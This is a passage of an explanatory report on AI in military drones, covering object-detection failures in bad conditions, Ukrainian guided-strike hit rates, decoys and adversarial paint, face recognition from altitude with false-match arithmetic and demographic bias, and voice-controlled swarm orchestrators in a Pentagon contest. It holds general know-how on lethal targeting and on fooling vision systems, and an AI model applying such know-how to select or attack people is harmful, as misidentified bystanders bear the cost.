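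A threshold that works best in one setting can also work poorly in another. In clear images, the detector with the 0.96 threshold found about 964 of 1,097 people and raised 33 false alarms. Vinaykumar and Kamasani then added simulated sun glare on water and kept the same threshold, as a crew in mid-flight would have to. With the glare, the detector found about 690 people and raised 655 false alarms.

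### Recognising a target and judging an attack

Following an object that a person has marked is the easiest task for a vision system. The person has already identified the target, so the software only has to match each frame with the one before. Tracking can still fail. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, describes footage of a Russian Lancet loitering munition that locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris.

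Finding objects of a known type is harder, because the software has to recognise trucks or tanks it has never processed, from any angle and against any background. One Ukrainian system, ZIR, has categories for infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, among others. These labels describe appearance, so a car labelled civilian may be carrying soldiers, and a detector may label a man in a green jacket as infantry because he is dressed like the soldiers in its training images.

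Whether a person or vehicle is a lawful target often depends on facts that no camera can record. From a hundred metres up, a farmer with a length of pipe and a fighter with a rifle can look the same. The law protects a fighter who is surrendering, but he wears the same uniform as he did a minute earlier. Developers could train software to detect raised hands, but a badly wounded man may be unable to raise his.

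A tank is a military object almost wherever it is, so recognising one settles much of the question of whether it can lawfully be attacked, though not whether there are civilians beside it. Recognising a person, or a vehicle that both soldiers and civilians use, settles much less.

Ukraine's 2026 campaign against Russian supply routes involves many such vehicles. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps says that intelligence staff tell drone crews which types of vehicle and cargo to hit. A camera can identify a fuel tanker but not who the fuel is for. Army Recognition's *Ukraine's new AI-powered drone campaign across Crimea could collapse Russia's Southern Front* (2026) says that soldiers and civilians in Crimea share a fuel distribution system. Civilian trucks were also using the roads,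 and in May 2026 the Russian-appointed governor of occupied Kherson restricted their movement on one of the highways under attack, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026).

The Azov officer said the software could recognise a type of target and attack it with no operator involved, but that his corps leaves the decision to a person. An operator watching the video can't see inside a tanker either, but may know that a military convoy left a depot an hour ago. The operator can also let the vehicle pass or ask for a second drone to take a closer look. Developers could give software some of the same information. It would then have to weigh evidence about who is using the vehicle, but ordinary detection tests only measure whether it finds an object and labels it correctly.

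### Hit rates in Ukraine

Published hit rates suggest that terminal guidance makes small attack drones much more accurate, but they all come from people who fly, buy or sell the drones. CSIS interviewed Ukrainian officials and operators, and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* relays an estimate that an unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters in 2024. DroneXL (2026) quotes a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, an attack drone from a company founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt.

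| Kind of drone | Hit rate | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Small manual drones, most missions | 10–15% | Operators interviewed by CSIS |
| Small manual drones, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Operators interviewed by CSIS |
| Manual drones under heavy jamming | 30–50% | Ukrainian official, in GZERO Media |
| Drones with autonomous navigation to the target | 70–80% | Interviews by CSIS |
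| Bumblebee with terminal guidance | Over 70% | Maker's pamphlet, in DroneXL |

The size of the improvement depends on which pilots the guided drones are compared with. CSIS uses a baseline success rate of 10–20% and concludes that guidance makes a strike three or four times more likely to succeed. On the same figures, the improvement over highly skilled pilots is between 1.4 and 2.7 times. Guidance therefore seems to help average pilots most, which matters to an army that has to train thousands of pilots. CSIS reports that operators can learn to use such systems in half an hour to a day.

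None of these figures comes from a controlled trial with the same pilots, targets and weather. Crews may save guided drones for large targets on clear days, which would make the software look better than it is. CSIS's interviewees also counted any strike within a "reasonable radius" as a hit. At that accuracy, a drone would probably hit a tank but not necessarily a weak part of it. A New York Times report archived in the AI Incident Database describes a Bumblebee attack on a building where Russian soldiers were thought to be hiding. After drones flown by people had missed, the Bumblebee lost its connection during its dive, continued by itself and exploded against an outside wall. The guidance worked, but the newspaper could not establish whether the strike had harmed any soldiers.

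Estimates of range vary even more. CSIS found that software could recognise targets from an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions, compared with 300 metres for earlier versions. Yet a Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by Stepanenko said in May 2025 that the cameras on small drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres, and that the drones had trouble following moving targets. Different cameras may explain much of the disagreement. If a cheap camera spreads 700 pixels across a 120-degree view, each pixel covers about 1.5 metres at a distance of 500 metres, so a six-metre truck is four pixels long. A narrower view or a sharper sensor puts many more pixels on the truck. Range matters because portable Russian jammers typically protect 200 to 300 metres around a target, and a drone that locks on from further away no longer needs its radio link once it is within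 the jammer's range.

### Darkness, smoke and fog

Ukraine's hit rates do not show how the software performs at night or in bad weather. Some of the most detailed public measurements come from civilian research. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, of Flower Mound High School in the United States, used wilderness photographs taken from high altitude and photographs of staged rescue scenes taken from lower down. They altered both sets to imitate nine conditions, each at three strengths. The table shows the share of people that the three detectors found in clear images and in eight of the conditions at full strength.

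| Condition | Wilderness, high altitude | Staged scenes, lower altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Sun glare on water | 61–68% | 63–67% |
| Partial cover by floodwater | 33–47% | 46–50% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Muddy tint | 2–16% | 7–19% |
| Rain | 0–6% | 78–86% |
| Motion blur | 0% | 33–48% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

The low-light images simulated a dim dusk, with about 1/22 of the original light. Lowering the detectors' threshold would not have prevented the failure, because a measure that covers every possible threshold also fell almost to zero. In another test, on 300 real photographs taken at dusk or at night, one detector found 2 of 759 people. The change of setting probably also contributed, because the detector had trained on images of open country and these photographs showed city scenes.

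The other results are hard to predict by eye. The simulated smoke and dust reduced contrast by almost the same amount, but one detector found 39% of the people in the staged scenes through smoke and only 6% through dust. The difference between the two columns for rain and blur is less meaningful because Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled both effects to the size of the image, which made the effects several times bigger relative to the people in the much larger wilderness photographs.

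Most of the detectors' errors were missing a person entirely, not putting the box in the wrong place, so a screen with no boxes could mean that the field was empty or that it was full of people the software had failed to detect. If a weapon relies on the same kind of software to hold fire when bystanders are present, missing a civilian is far more dangerous than missing an enemy, which is mainly a lost opportunity.

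Fog can cause false detections as well. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) found that dense fog and a drone's height together blur objects until software confuses them with the background. Developers often lack the images to test for this. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports that Anti-UAV300, a large collection of footage for testing systems that track drones from the ground, shows only clear weather.

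Military drones can carry sensors that Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not test, such as thermal cameras. These record heat and don't need daylight, so the study's low-light results do not apply to them. CSIS reports that fog, rain and snow can significantly weaken both infrared sensors and ordinary cameras, and that radar and acoustic detection also have limits.

### Distribution shift

Many of these failures are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use, which raises its error rate. The difference may come from the weather, a new season, a cheaper camera, a burnt-out street or a vehicle that the enemy has just introduced. Good test results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model will work in conditions unlike those of the test.

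The usual remedy is to train on more varied images. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites a comparison in which training on bad-weather images generally worked better than cleaning up each image before detection. But the benefit may not carry over to real conditions. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani added moderately darkened images to the training set, the detectors found 6–19% of the people in the darkest simulated images, up from zero. On the real night photographs, the detector that had improved most found 4 of the 759 people, up from 2. Another detector got noticeably worse in 17 of the 24 conditions without darkness.

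Real combat footage should help more than simulation. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train targeting models on 500,000 hours of video from the war in Ukraine. Such footage contains mud, smoke, wreckage and camouflage that staged pictures tend to lack. But it comes from one war, so a model trained on it could do badly in a desert or against an army with different vehicles.

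Ukrainian companies mostly train small models on small sets of images, according to CSIS. Small models run on cheap chips, and the companies can retrain them quickly when conditions change. But someone has to keep collecting and labelling new images. A weapon stored for two years without an update will enter combat with software trained on images at least two years old.

### Disguises, decoys and painted trucks

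An enemy can also cause distribution shift on purpose. *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023) recounts a DARPA trial described in a book by the former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre. A DARPA team spent six days with a group of US Marines improving a system meant to detect people, and the Marines then tried to beat it. According to Business Insider, the team put a robot in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight Marines tried to reach and touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked up behind branches from a fir tree.

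The tricks fooled the system, probably because it had learned to detect people walking normally. A human guard would have noticed laughter coming from a box. The trial is an anecdote about one older system, with no published detection rate. Developers could easily add somersaulting Marines to the training images, but they cannot add every trick that soldiers might invent later.

Decoys cause the opposite error, making the software report a target that isn't there. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake artillery, and camouflage their real equipment. CSIS describes decoys and camouflage as a serious problem for target recognition, but also says that AI can pick out decoys and camouflaged vehicles that people miss. Both can be true at different times, since a model retrained on recent decoys may recognise them until the enemy builds better ones. A thermal camera can help by showing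 whether an engine has been running, but a cold tank may be either a decoy or a real tank that has been parked all night.

An adversarial pattern is a marking designed to make a model miss or mislabel an object that people can still recognise easily. Researchers usually design one by testing many variations against the model itself, or a similar one, and keeping those that lower its score most. In spring 2026 some Russian trucks appeared with bold white zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls that extended over their wheels and tyres. Army Recognition says the paint is meant to break up the outline and proportions that many Ukrainian drones use to recognise vehicles, but considers its effect uncertain.

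There is no public evidence that the painters tested their patterns on the drones' software. Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software to stop the enemy from copying it, which should also make it harder to design a pattern against it. The paint could even make the trucks easier to identify, because once developers have enough pictures of striped trucks, they can train a model to look for the stripes, which ordinary civilian trucks do not have.

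### The June 2025 assessment and what has changed

Stepanenko concluded in a report for ISW that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025, and that promises of an immediate revolution were premature. Stepanenko distinguished drones that carry out a trained task, such as locking on to a target, from those that choose targets and adapt to the battlefield without an operator. Drones with machine vision still carried out only trained tasks, because they could not distinguish targets independently. Ukraine was short of money, computing power and specialists, and Russia still lacked a shared system for collecting battlefield data to train its models. Both armies were turning instead to drones controlled through fibre-optic cable.

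The judgement about scale was out of date within about a year. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI terminal guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for mid-range ones. A defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) said that Ukraine had used that many Hornets in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. By comparison, in 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones of all types, out of nearly two million drones. ISW itself reported in May 2026 that the Hornet and other new systems had given Ukraine the initiative in strikes at intermediate range, but it attributed Ukraine's wider success to several causes, including better planning and attacks on Russian air defences.

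The claim that vision drones cannot distinguish targets is also partly out of date. Army Recognition reports that the Hornet can identify, classify and attack moving vehicles without continuous operator control, which matches the Azov officer's account. The software can therefore tell a truck from a car, but not necessarily a military truck from a civilian one. Russia has been adding similar functions. The ZALA Z-16E, a reconnaissance drone that works with export versions of the Lancet, now detects, identifies and tracks targets automatically, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality*.

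Stepanenko's forecast has held up better. Stepanenko expected AI drones to start with specific jobs, such as attacking armoured vehicles or aircraft, before they could operate fully on the battlefield. The Hornet has mainly been used to hunt supply vehicles, which suits machine vision because trucks are large and have to use known roads. Its success rate is unclear. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) cites 130 analyst-assessed strikes on supply vehicles in May 2026, but that count includes several types of drone and covers an earlier period than the figure of 10,000 Hornets, so the two numbers cannot be combined into a hit rate.

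## Could a machine identify a particular person by face and act on it?

Detection software can label someone in an image as a person. Face recognition can attach a name, which an armed force would need to find one commander in a crowd. It works very well on clear, close photographs but is much less reliable from a drone or at several hundred metres. Even a low error rate produces many false matches when thousands of people pass the camera. A developer could connect face recognition to the software that tracks and steers towards a target, but there is no publicly confirmed case of a face match alone triggering an attack.

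### How face matching works

Facial recognition software finds the face in an image, then crops and straightens it. A neural network turns the result into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face. Developers train the network on many photographs of many people, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. To compare two faces, the software calculates a score for how similar their templates are.

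The system reports a match if the score reaches a threshold that the system's owner chooses. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk about testing at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a search whose best three candidates score 3.142, 2.998 and 1.626. A threshold of 3.0 accepts the first and rejects the second, although they are almost equally similar to the face in the picture. NIST warns that these scores, like a detector's, are not probabilities.

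One-to-one checking compares a face with a single stored template, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. A list search, or one-to-many matching, compares the face with every template on a list. This is harder because each extra name adds another chance of a false match, and the person in the picture may not be on the list.

Grother distinguishes two ways of using a list search. In an investigation, the software returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps eight, however low their scores, and a person decides whether any is right. In "lights out" use, the software returns only candidates above the threshold, and nobody reviews the result. A weapon that attacked on a face match without human oversight would use the search in this second way, so two error rates matter most. The miss rate is the share of listed people the software fails to recognise. The false alarm rate is the share of unlisted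 people it matches to somebody on the list. As in object detection, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

### Results with good images

Software can now check very accurately whether two good photographs show the same person, even when it is far from the best available. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that in NIST results from March 2026, an algorithm ranked 112th out of more than 350 missed about 1% of matching pairs of border photographs. It was set to allow one false match in a million comparisons.

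List searches can also work on a huge scale. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself among photographs of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten recent algorithms. They ranked the portrait first, with a high score, when given a 2014 photograph of him in full profile and a 2007 photograph with his head tilted 55 degrees up or down. This test used photographs of only one man, though, and some of his other photographs produced a weak match or none.

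The age of the stored photograph matters most for people who were young when it was taken. One 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the photograph on the list had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. An army would have this problem if its only picture of a 24-year-old fighter was from school.

Identifying people in video when they are not posing is harder, but it has improved a great deal. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage. Misses fell from 35% to 5% on a concourse, with a list of 48,000 people, and from 62% to 20% in television news footage, with a list of only 935. Many people in the news footage had turned their heads well away from the camera, and their stored photographs were also not taken under controlled conditions. For both years, the thresholds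 allowed 10 false alarms in the concourse test and 100 in the news test.

### Distance, steep angles and covered faces

A long lens can make facial recognition possible from far away. In NIST's long-range tests, the subjects cooperated, the list held 48,000 people and the threshold allowed 1% false alarms. Hom and colleagues found that recognition was possible at 300 metres, even through strong turbulence, where air of uneven temperature makes the image shimmer. Accuracy dropped sharply at 650 metres and beyond.

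The number of pixels on the face matters more than distance. In *GaitFace*, Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) filmed 70 volunteers outdoors and compared the footage one-to-one with videos the volunteers had recorded on mobile phones. At 100 metres with a zoom lens, a face measured about 210 by 250 pixels, and four algorithms missed 0.4% to 2.5% of matches. Without the zoom, the face shrank to 18 by 22 pixels. The best algorithms recognised about 80% of people from ground level, but only when they combined 40 video frames.

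Without the zoom, recognition from a third-floor window was little better than guessing. When Komaty and colleagues set the threshold so that the rates of misses and false matches were equal, both were between 37% and 44%, compared with 50% for guessing. The camera was about 10 metres up, so at 100 metres it looked down by only about 6 degrees. The zoom camera was on the same floor, which suggests that the lack of detail reduced accuracy more than the height did. A drone could also carry a zoom lens, but the lens adds weight and covers a narrow area, so something else has to determine where to point it.

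Low resolution can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows an image of 32 by 24 pixels that scored highly against a photograph of a different person. A threshold that is safe for passport photographs may therefore be unsafe for distant faces, and an operator who lowers it to find more people would cause more false matches.

The most relevant research for drones comes from BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range), a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) calls identifying people from the air very challenging, even for humans. BRIAR's test footage comes from up to 1,000 metres away and from drones up to 400 metres high, at angles of up to 50 degrees. In *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025) used this footage to test FarSight, a system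 that combines a person's face, body shape and way of walking.

FarSight is a system that identifies people by face, gait and body shape. On difficult footage in which faces were still visible, it missed 57% of people on its watchlist when it used the face alone and 45% when it used all three, with false alarms held to 1%. When faces were covered, too small or otherwise unusable, it missed 83% with the face alone and 69% with all three. In a separate test, software that corrected for air turbulence reduced misses only slightly, from 52.4% to 49.9%.

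NIST also tested FarSight independently, with different stored photographs, and its miss rate was 32%. Two commercial systems had miss rates of 53% and 66%. The rates were this high even though the lists searched averaged only 559 people.

FarSight did much better when it could return several candidates. Using all three kinds of evidence, it placed the right person in its top 20 in 95.5% of searches for people who were on the list. This could help an analyst who has time to check 20 names, but it would be useless for triggering a weapon because at least 19 of the 20 candidates are wrong.

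Accuracy depends on more than distance. In tests of an earlier version, *FarSight* (2023) reported that face matching ranked the right person in the top 20 for 66% of clips at 100 metres, 91% at 400 metres and 73% from drones. Its developers attributed the better results at longer range to cameras that resembled those in the training data, another case of distribution shift.

None of these tests measures the effect of ordinary face masks separately, but a mask or scarf hides part of what the software compares. Grother quotes a warning from Apple that its phones' face recognition is more likely to confuse twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13, and that using it with a mask makes confusion even more likely for these groups. Soldiers often cover their faces to keep out cold and dust or to avoid being recognized, and a helmet hides more of the head from a camera above.

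### An illustration with 10,000 people

Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera, and an army is looking for one of them. The software has a 90% chance of recognising that person and a 0.1% chance of falsely matching each of the others. These figures are invented and assume a list with one name on it.

Suppose facial recognition software scans a crowd containing the person sought and 9,999 bystanders. If it has a 90% chance of flagging the person sought and a 0.1% chance of flagging each bystander, it will produce an average of 0.9 correct alerts and about 10 false ones (9,999 × 0.001). About 8% of alerts would therefore be correct (0.9 ÷ 10.9). A weapon that attacked on every alert would attack about ten bystanders on average and have a 90% chance of attacking the person sought.

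A longer list makes this worse. If the software compares each face separately with every name, a bystander's chance of matching at least one of *N* names is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^*N*. The table assumes only one listed person is in the crowd.

| Names on the list | Bystanders flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10 | 8% |
| 10 | About 100 | 0.9% |
| 100 | About 950 | 0.09% |
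| 1,000 | About 6,300 | 0.01% |

If more people on the list walked past, a larger share of the alerts would be correct. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* also cautions that the formula does not fit all list-search algorithms, because some do not work as a series of separate comparisons.

The system's owner can offset the extra false alarms from a longer list by raising the match threshold. To keep false alarms at about ten with 1,000 names, the chance of a false match in each comparison would have to fall from one in a thousand to one in a million. Ordinary software achieved this on the border photographs while missing about 1% of matches. With images that good and a single name on the list, about 99% of alerts would be right, even in a crowd of 10,000.

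The results are very different with drone footage. If FarSight performed as it did in the NIST test on the same crowd, it would have a 68% chance of recognising the person sought and would flag about 100 other people, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct.

An alert is also more likely to be right if the person is already likely to be present. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) lists this likelihood as one of the ways uses of face recognition differ. Suppose reliable intelligence has placed the wanted person in a house with nine others. With the original error rates and one name, about 99% of alerts would be right. But most of that confidence comes from the intelligence, and if it is wrong and the person has left, every alert will be false.

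A false alert does less harm if somebody can investigate it before acting. Soldiers at a checkpoint can look at documents, ask questions and let a person go, though people acting on a false match do not always use the evidence in front of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches by March 2026. In one, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking before releasing her, although the suspect in the surveillance video was not pregnant.

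### Who gets falsely matched

The illustration gives every bystander the same chance of a false match, but real rates differ between groups. In a 2019 study, NIST found that false match rates often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Miss rates varied less, often by a factor of less than three. With high-quality photographs, false matches were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people. The differences also depended on the software. In its summary of the study, NIST (2019) noted that the most equitable algorithms for list searches were also among the most accurate.

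In a more recent example from Grother, the threshold was meant to give one false alarm in 500 searches, but the actual rate was about 1 in 16 for East Asian women and 1 in 1,300 for East European men. If 10,000 people passed the camera, the software would wrongly flag about 625 if they were all East Asian women, or about 8 if they were all East European men. An average false alarm rate could hide this difference.

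Better cameras would not remove the differences in false matches between groups. NIST explains that false matches happen mainly because two people's faces are similar, and that the differences appear even in pristine images, possibly because the training data contained too few people from some groups. Missed matches depend much more on how the picture is taken. Dark-skinned people are harder to recognise in underexposed images, fair-skinned people in overexposed ones, and very tall or short people when the camera is at the wrong height.

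List searches can magnify the differences if both the list and the passers-by include many people from an affected group. This would be common in war, because a list of suspected local fighters would be mostly men from the same region as the people walking past. Siblings are also more likely than strangers to be falsely matched with each other, and identical twins even more so. A fighter's brother who lives at the same address could be the person most likely to be mistaken for him, as well as the most likely to walk past the camera.

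Komaty and colleagues' volunteers had mostly light skin, so their results say little about how such errors would fall on other populations.

### From a match to an action

To act on a match by itself, a machine has to identify a person, track them and carry out a response. The response could be as mild as saving a picture or turning a camera. It could also be an attack, if a developer passed the person's position to the kind of guidance software that attack drones already use for vehicles.

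The face may be visible for only a second or two, so the machine has to follow the body after the person turns away. Liu and colleagues describe a clip of three people in which one blocked the camera's view of another, and a standard tracker then switched their identities. A weapon using that tracker could attack the wrong person even after matching the right face. The FarSight developers reduced such errors by storing details of each person's appearance and checking them when the person reappeared, but people in similar uniforms would be harder to tell apart.

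FarSight processed seven frames a second on a workstation graphics card, which would be a heavy load for a small aircraft. Simpler face matching needs much less computing power. One algorithm that Komaty and colleagues tested, EdgeFace, was designed for small devices and did better than a much larger one on the low-resolution faces filmed from the ground. A drone hovering close to an uncovered face could plausibly do the matching on board, without a radio link. But a drone that close would be easy to hear and shoot at, which is one reason armed forces want recognition at long range.

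A weapon sent after one named person would be hard to classify. Under the US directive, it could arguably be semi-autonomous because an operator has selected an individual target, but the software would identify which person in the street was that target. The department's condition for missiles that lock on after launch is that only the chosen targets are likely to be in view, and a drone searching a market for one face could hardly meet it.

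A correct match identifies a person, but it does not show whether an attack would be lawful or whether the person belonged on the list. Mike Ryder of Lancaster University, quoted in Newsweek's *DoD AI Drones That Can Recognize Faces Pose Ethical Minefield*, considers whether people belong on the list the main ethical problem, since better cameras or software would not correct a list built on poor evidence.

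### The public record

In the best-known drone project, a small research contract, the US Air Force Research Laboratory paid RealNetworks, a Seattle software company, to adapt its face recognition software, SAFR, to a small autonomous drone for special operations and intelligence-gathering. Newsweek, citing New Scientist, reported the contract's value as $800,000. HigherGov's *Purchase Order FA864922P0006* lists it as $729,056 and shows that the work ran from October 2021 to December 2022.

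The planned drone would identify people and send the information to remote human operators, even when communications were poor. According to the contract's description, the work would also "open the opportunity for real-time autonomous response by the robot". The description does not mention a weapon or define the response, which might mean following someone. HigherGov lists the contract as complete, but this does not show that the Air Force used the drone.

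RealNetworks had also won an Air Force contract for ground vehicles in April 2021. According to Biometric Update's *RealNetworks wins facial recognition and AI analytics contract with US Air Force*, the vehicles were for guarding perimeters and for search and rescue. The software was to run on an Nvidia Jetson, a compact computer suited to robots. It was again meant to identify people, and a robot that recognises a base's staff could raise fewer false alarms about intruders.

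Israel's use of face recognition in Gaza is better evidence of wartime practice. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Israeli military intelligence was using software from the Israeli company Corsight, together with Google Photos, to identify Palestinians. Cameras at checkpoints scanned people leaving northern Gaza, and soldiers detained some of those the software matched to a list of wanted people. Intelligence officers told the newspaper that the technology had sometimes wrongly identified civilians as Hamas militants.

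In that account, the software identified people but did not steer a weapon or trigger an attack. Soldiers acted on the identifications. Lavender was a separate Israeli programme that used many kinds of data to propose people in Gaza as targets, and officers approved the targets it proposed.

BRIAR is the most advanced later programme with detailed public results. *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (2024) lists counterterrorism, border security and the protection of military forces among the possible uses of such research. FarSight can identify people and follow them through a video, but its published tests used recordings of volunteers and did not involve weapons.

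The lack of a confirmed attack is weaker evidence that none has happened than it would be for a large, visible weapon. A drone that found its victim by face would leave much the same wreckage as one flown by a pilot, and the army that launched it would hold the software records. The technical results still make widespread secret use unlikely, at least from long range, because a force that relied on face matches would miss many of its targets and hit many other people.

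## What does voice control change?

Voice control lets one person direct a group of uncrewed vehicles by talking. Speech recognition does not itself make the vehicles more autonomous, because the operator could type the same order. The bigger change comes from the orchestrator, the software that turns a commander's spoken or written order into tasks for many vehicles. The orchestrator has to fill in whatever the order leaves out, and the operator may never see how it did so.

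### From spoken order to machine action

An operator with two unarmed surveillance drones might say, "Watch the coast from the lighthouse to the river mouth until six, stay outside Zone Kilo and report any fast boats."

Speech recognition software first turns the sound into text. It cuts the recording into slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures the frequencies in each. A neural network trained on recorded speech then predicts the most likely words, using the surrounding words to settle doubtful ones. If an engine drowns out half of "river mouth", the software can probably still recover it, because few other phrases fit. Names and numbers are harder to recover because many would fit equally well, and some sound alike, such as "fifteen" and "fifty". Accents also make speech harder to recognise. Strachan reports in *Team Players* that a US Navy research centre has analysed differences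 in pronunciation so that machines can cope with accents and dialects.

A language model then sorts the words into fields such as task, area, end time, forbidden zone and what to report, and links each place name to a position on the map. If the map shows two lighthouses, or "six" could mean morning or evening, the software has to prompt the operator or guess. Strachan warns that large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, tend to fill in gaps and make assumptions. Most guesses may be right, which makes the wrong ones harder to notice.

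Spoken commands can leave out limits that the speaker thought were obvious. An operator who wants drones to keep radio silence but doesn't say so may find them transmitting video, which an enemy can detect. If the command doesn't include an end time, such as "until six", the drones might patrol until their batteries run low, or take turns recharging and continue for days.

Next, planning software divides the job into tasks. Here it splits the coast into northern and southern sectors and chooses from the set of actions each vehicle can perform, such as flying a patrol line or circling a boat. AI Spectrum India, in an account of US requirements for an orchestrator, calls these sets "platform playbooks".

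The software then assigns a vehicle to each task, often by minimizing some total quantity. Suppose it minimizes total flying time, and the direct route from Drone 1 to the southern sector crosses Zone Kilo.

| Plan | Flying time if the zone is ignored | Flying time if both drones avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 north, Drone 2 south | 10 + 40 = 50 minutes | 10 + 40 = 50 minutes |
| Drone 2 north, Drone 1 south | 12 + 20 = 32 minutes | 12 + 45 = 57 minutes |

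The first plan is better if the drones have to avoid Zone Kilo. But if noise wipes out the words "stay outside Zone Kilo" from the order the planner receives, the planner will choose the second plan and send Drone 1 through the zone, even though it is working correctly.

The same thing could happen even if the software recognised every word. Some planners treat a limit as an absolute rule, while others add a penalty for breaking it. If the developers set the penalty for entering the zone at 10 extra minutes of flying, the second plan would score 42 minutes and still beat the first.

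Finally, the orchestrator reports its plan and waits for the operator to confirm. If it only repeated the operator's words, the operator could catch a misheard zone name but not a wrong choice of lighthouse. The operator could catch either error by looking at a map showing both routes, but people often use voice control because their eyes and hands are busy. A spoken summary would then have to be short, so it might leave out the detail that was wrong.

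Confirmation also has to continue after launch. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes US guidance that an orchestrator must work with intermittent connections and show operators a realistic picture of communications, "preventing false assumptions of control". For example, if Drone 1 loses its link, the screen should show its last reported position and how old that report is. If the screen showed the drone moving smoothly along its planned route, the operator could believe that an order to turn back had arrived.

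### The Orchestrator Prize Challenge

The guidance comes from a US military contest, launched on January 13, 2026, to develop software, called an orchestrator, to control vehicles from different makers. Its sponsors are the US Navy, the Defense Innovation Unit (a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies) and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (part of US Special Operations Command). The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offers up to $100 million in awards, which several companies will probably share. The software must accept spoken, written and touch commands, and should eventually control aircraft, ground vehicles and boats.

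Companies had until January 25 to apply, and those chosen had to be ready to start testing within 10 days. The work takes place in "sprints", short stages of increasing difficulty, and any company that fails one is eliminated. The first stage involves only software, and later ones use real vehicles.

The sponsors want to run a fleet with fewer people. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* points out that commanders can't spare troops to operate drones one at a time, the way Ukrainian units do. The US military has tested swarms for more than a decade, but the Navy's earlier trials used only simple or choreographed manoeuvres.

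Parts of an orchestrator already exist. Word2Wave (University of Florida) and OceanChat (Georgia Tech and the University of Notre Dame) turn spoken or written instructions into mission plans for underwater vehicles. The American company Primordial Labs sells Anura, which lets people assign tasks to drones by voice, and says it has field-tested voice-operated drones with Army special operations troops. It is harder to make different kinds of vehicles work together and change their plan when something unexpected happens, without asking the operator each time.

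Most of what is known about the competitors comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources. Manson reports in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* that Elon Musk's SpaceX and its AI subsidiary, xAI, were among the few entrants selected and were expected to work together on the whole project. Musk had earlier called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

OpenAI had a narrower role as a partner in two successful bids from defence technology companies. In one, led by Applied Intuition, its technology would only convert commanders' instructions into digital commands. It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. An OpenAI spokesperson said the bids included the company's open-source technology and that OpenAI would ensure any use followed its policies.

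Anthropic also entered the drone swarm contest, during a wider dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* cites a person familiar with the proposal, who said the company's Claude model would translate a commander's intent and coordinate the fleet, but not make targeting or weapons decisions. According to this person, Anthropic did not think this would break its rule against fully autonomous weapons, because a human could still monitor and stop the system. The Pentagon did not select the bid, and the reason is not public.

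Google passed the selection but withdrew on February 11. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest* reports that Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work where its models were most effective, and did not address questions about the review. Both reasons may have contributed, and the published details don't show which mattered more.

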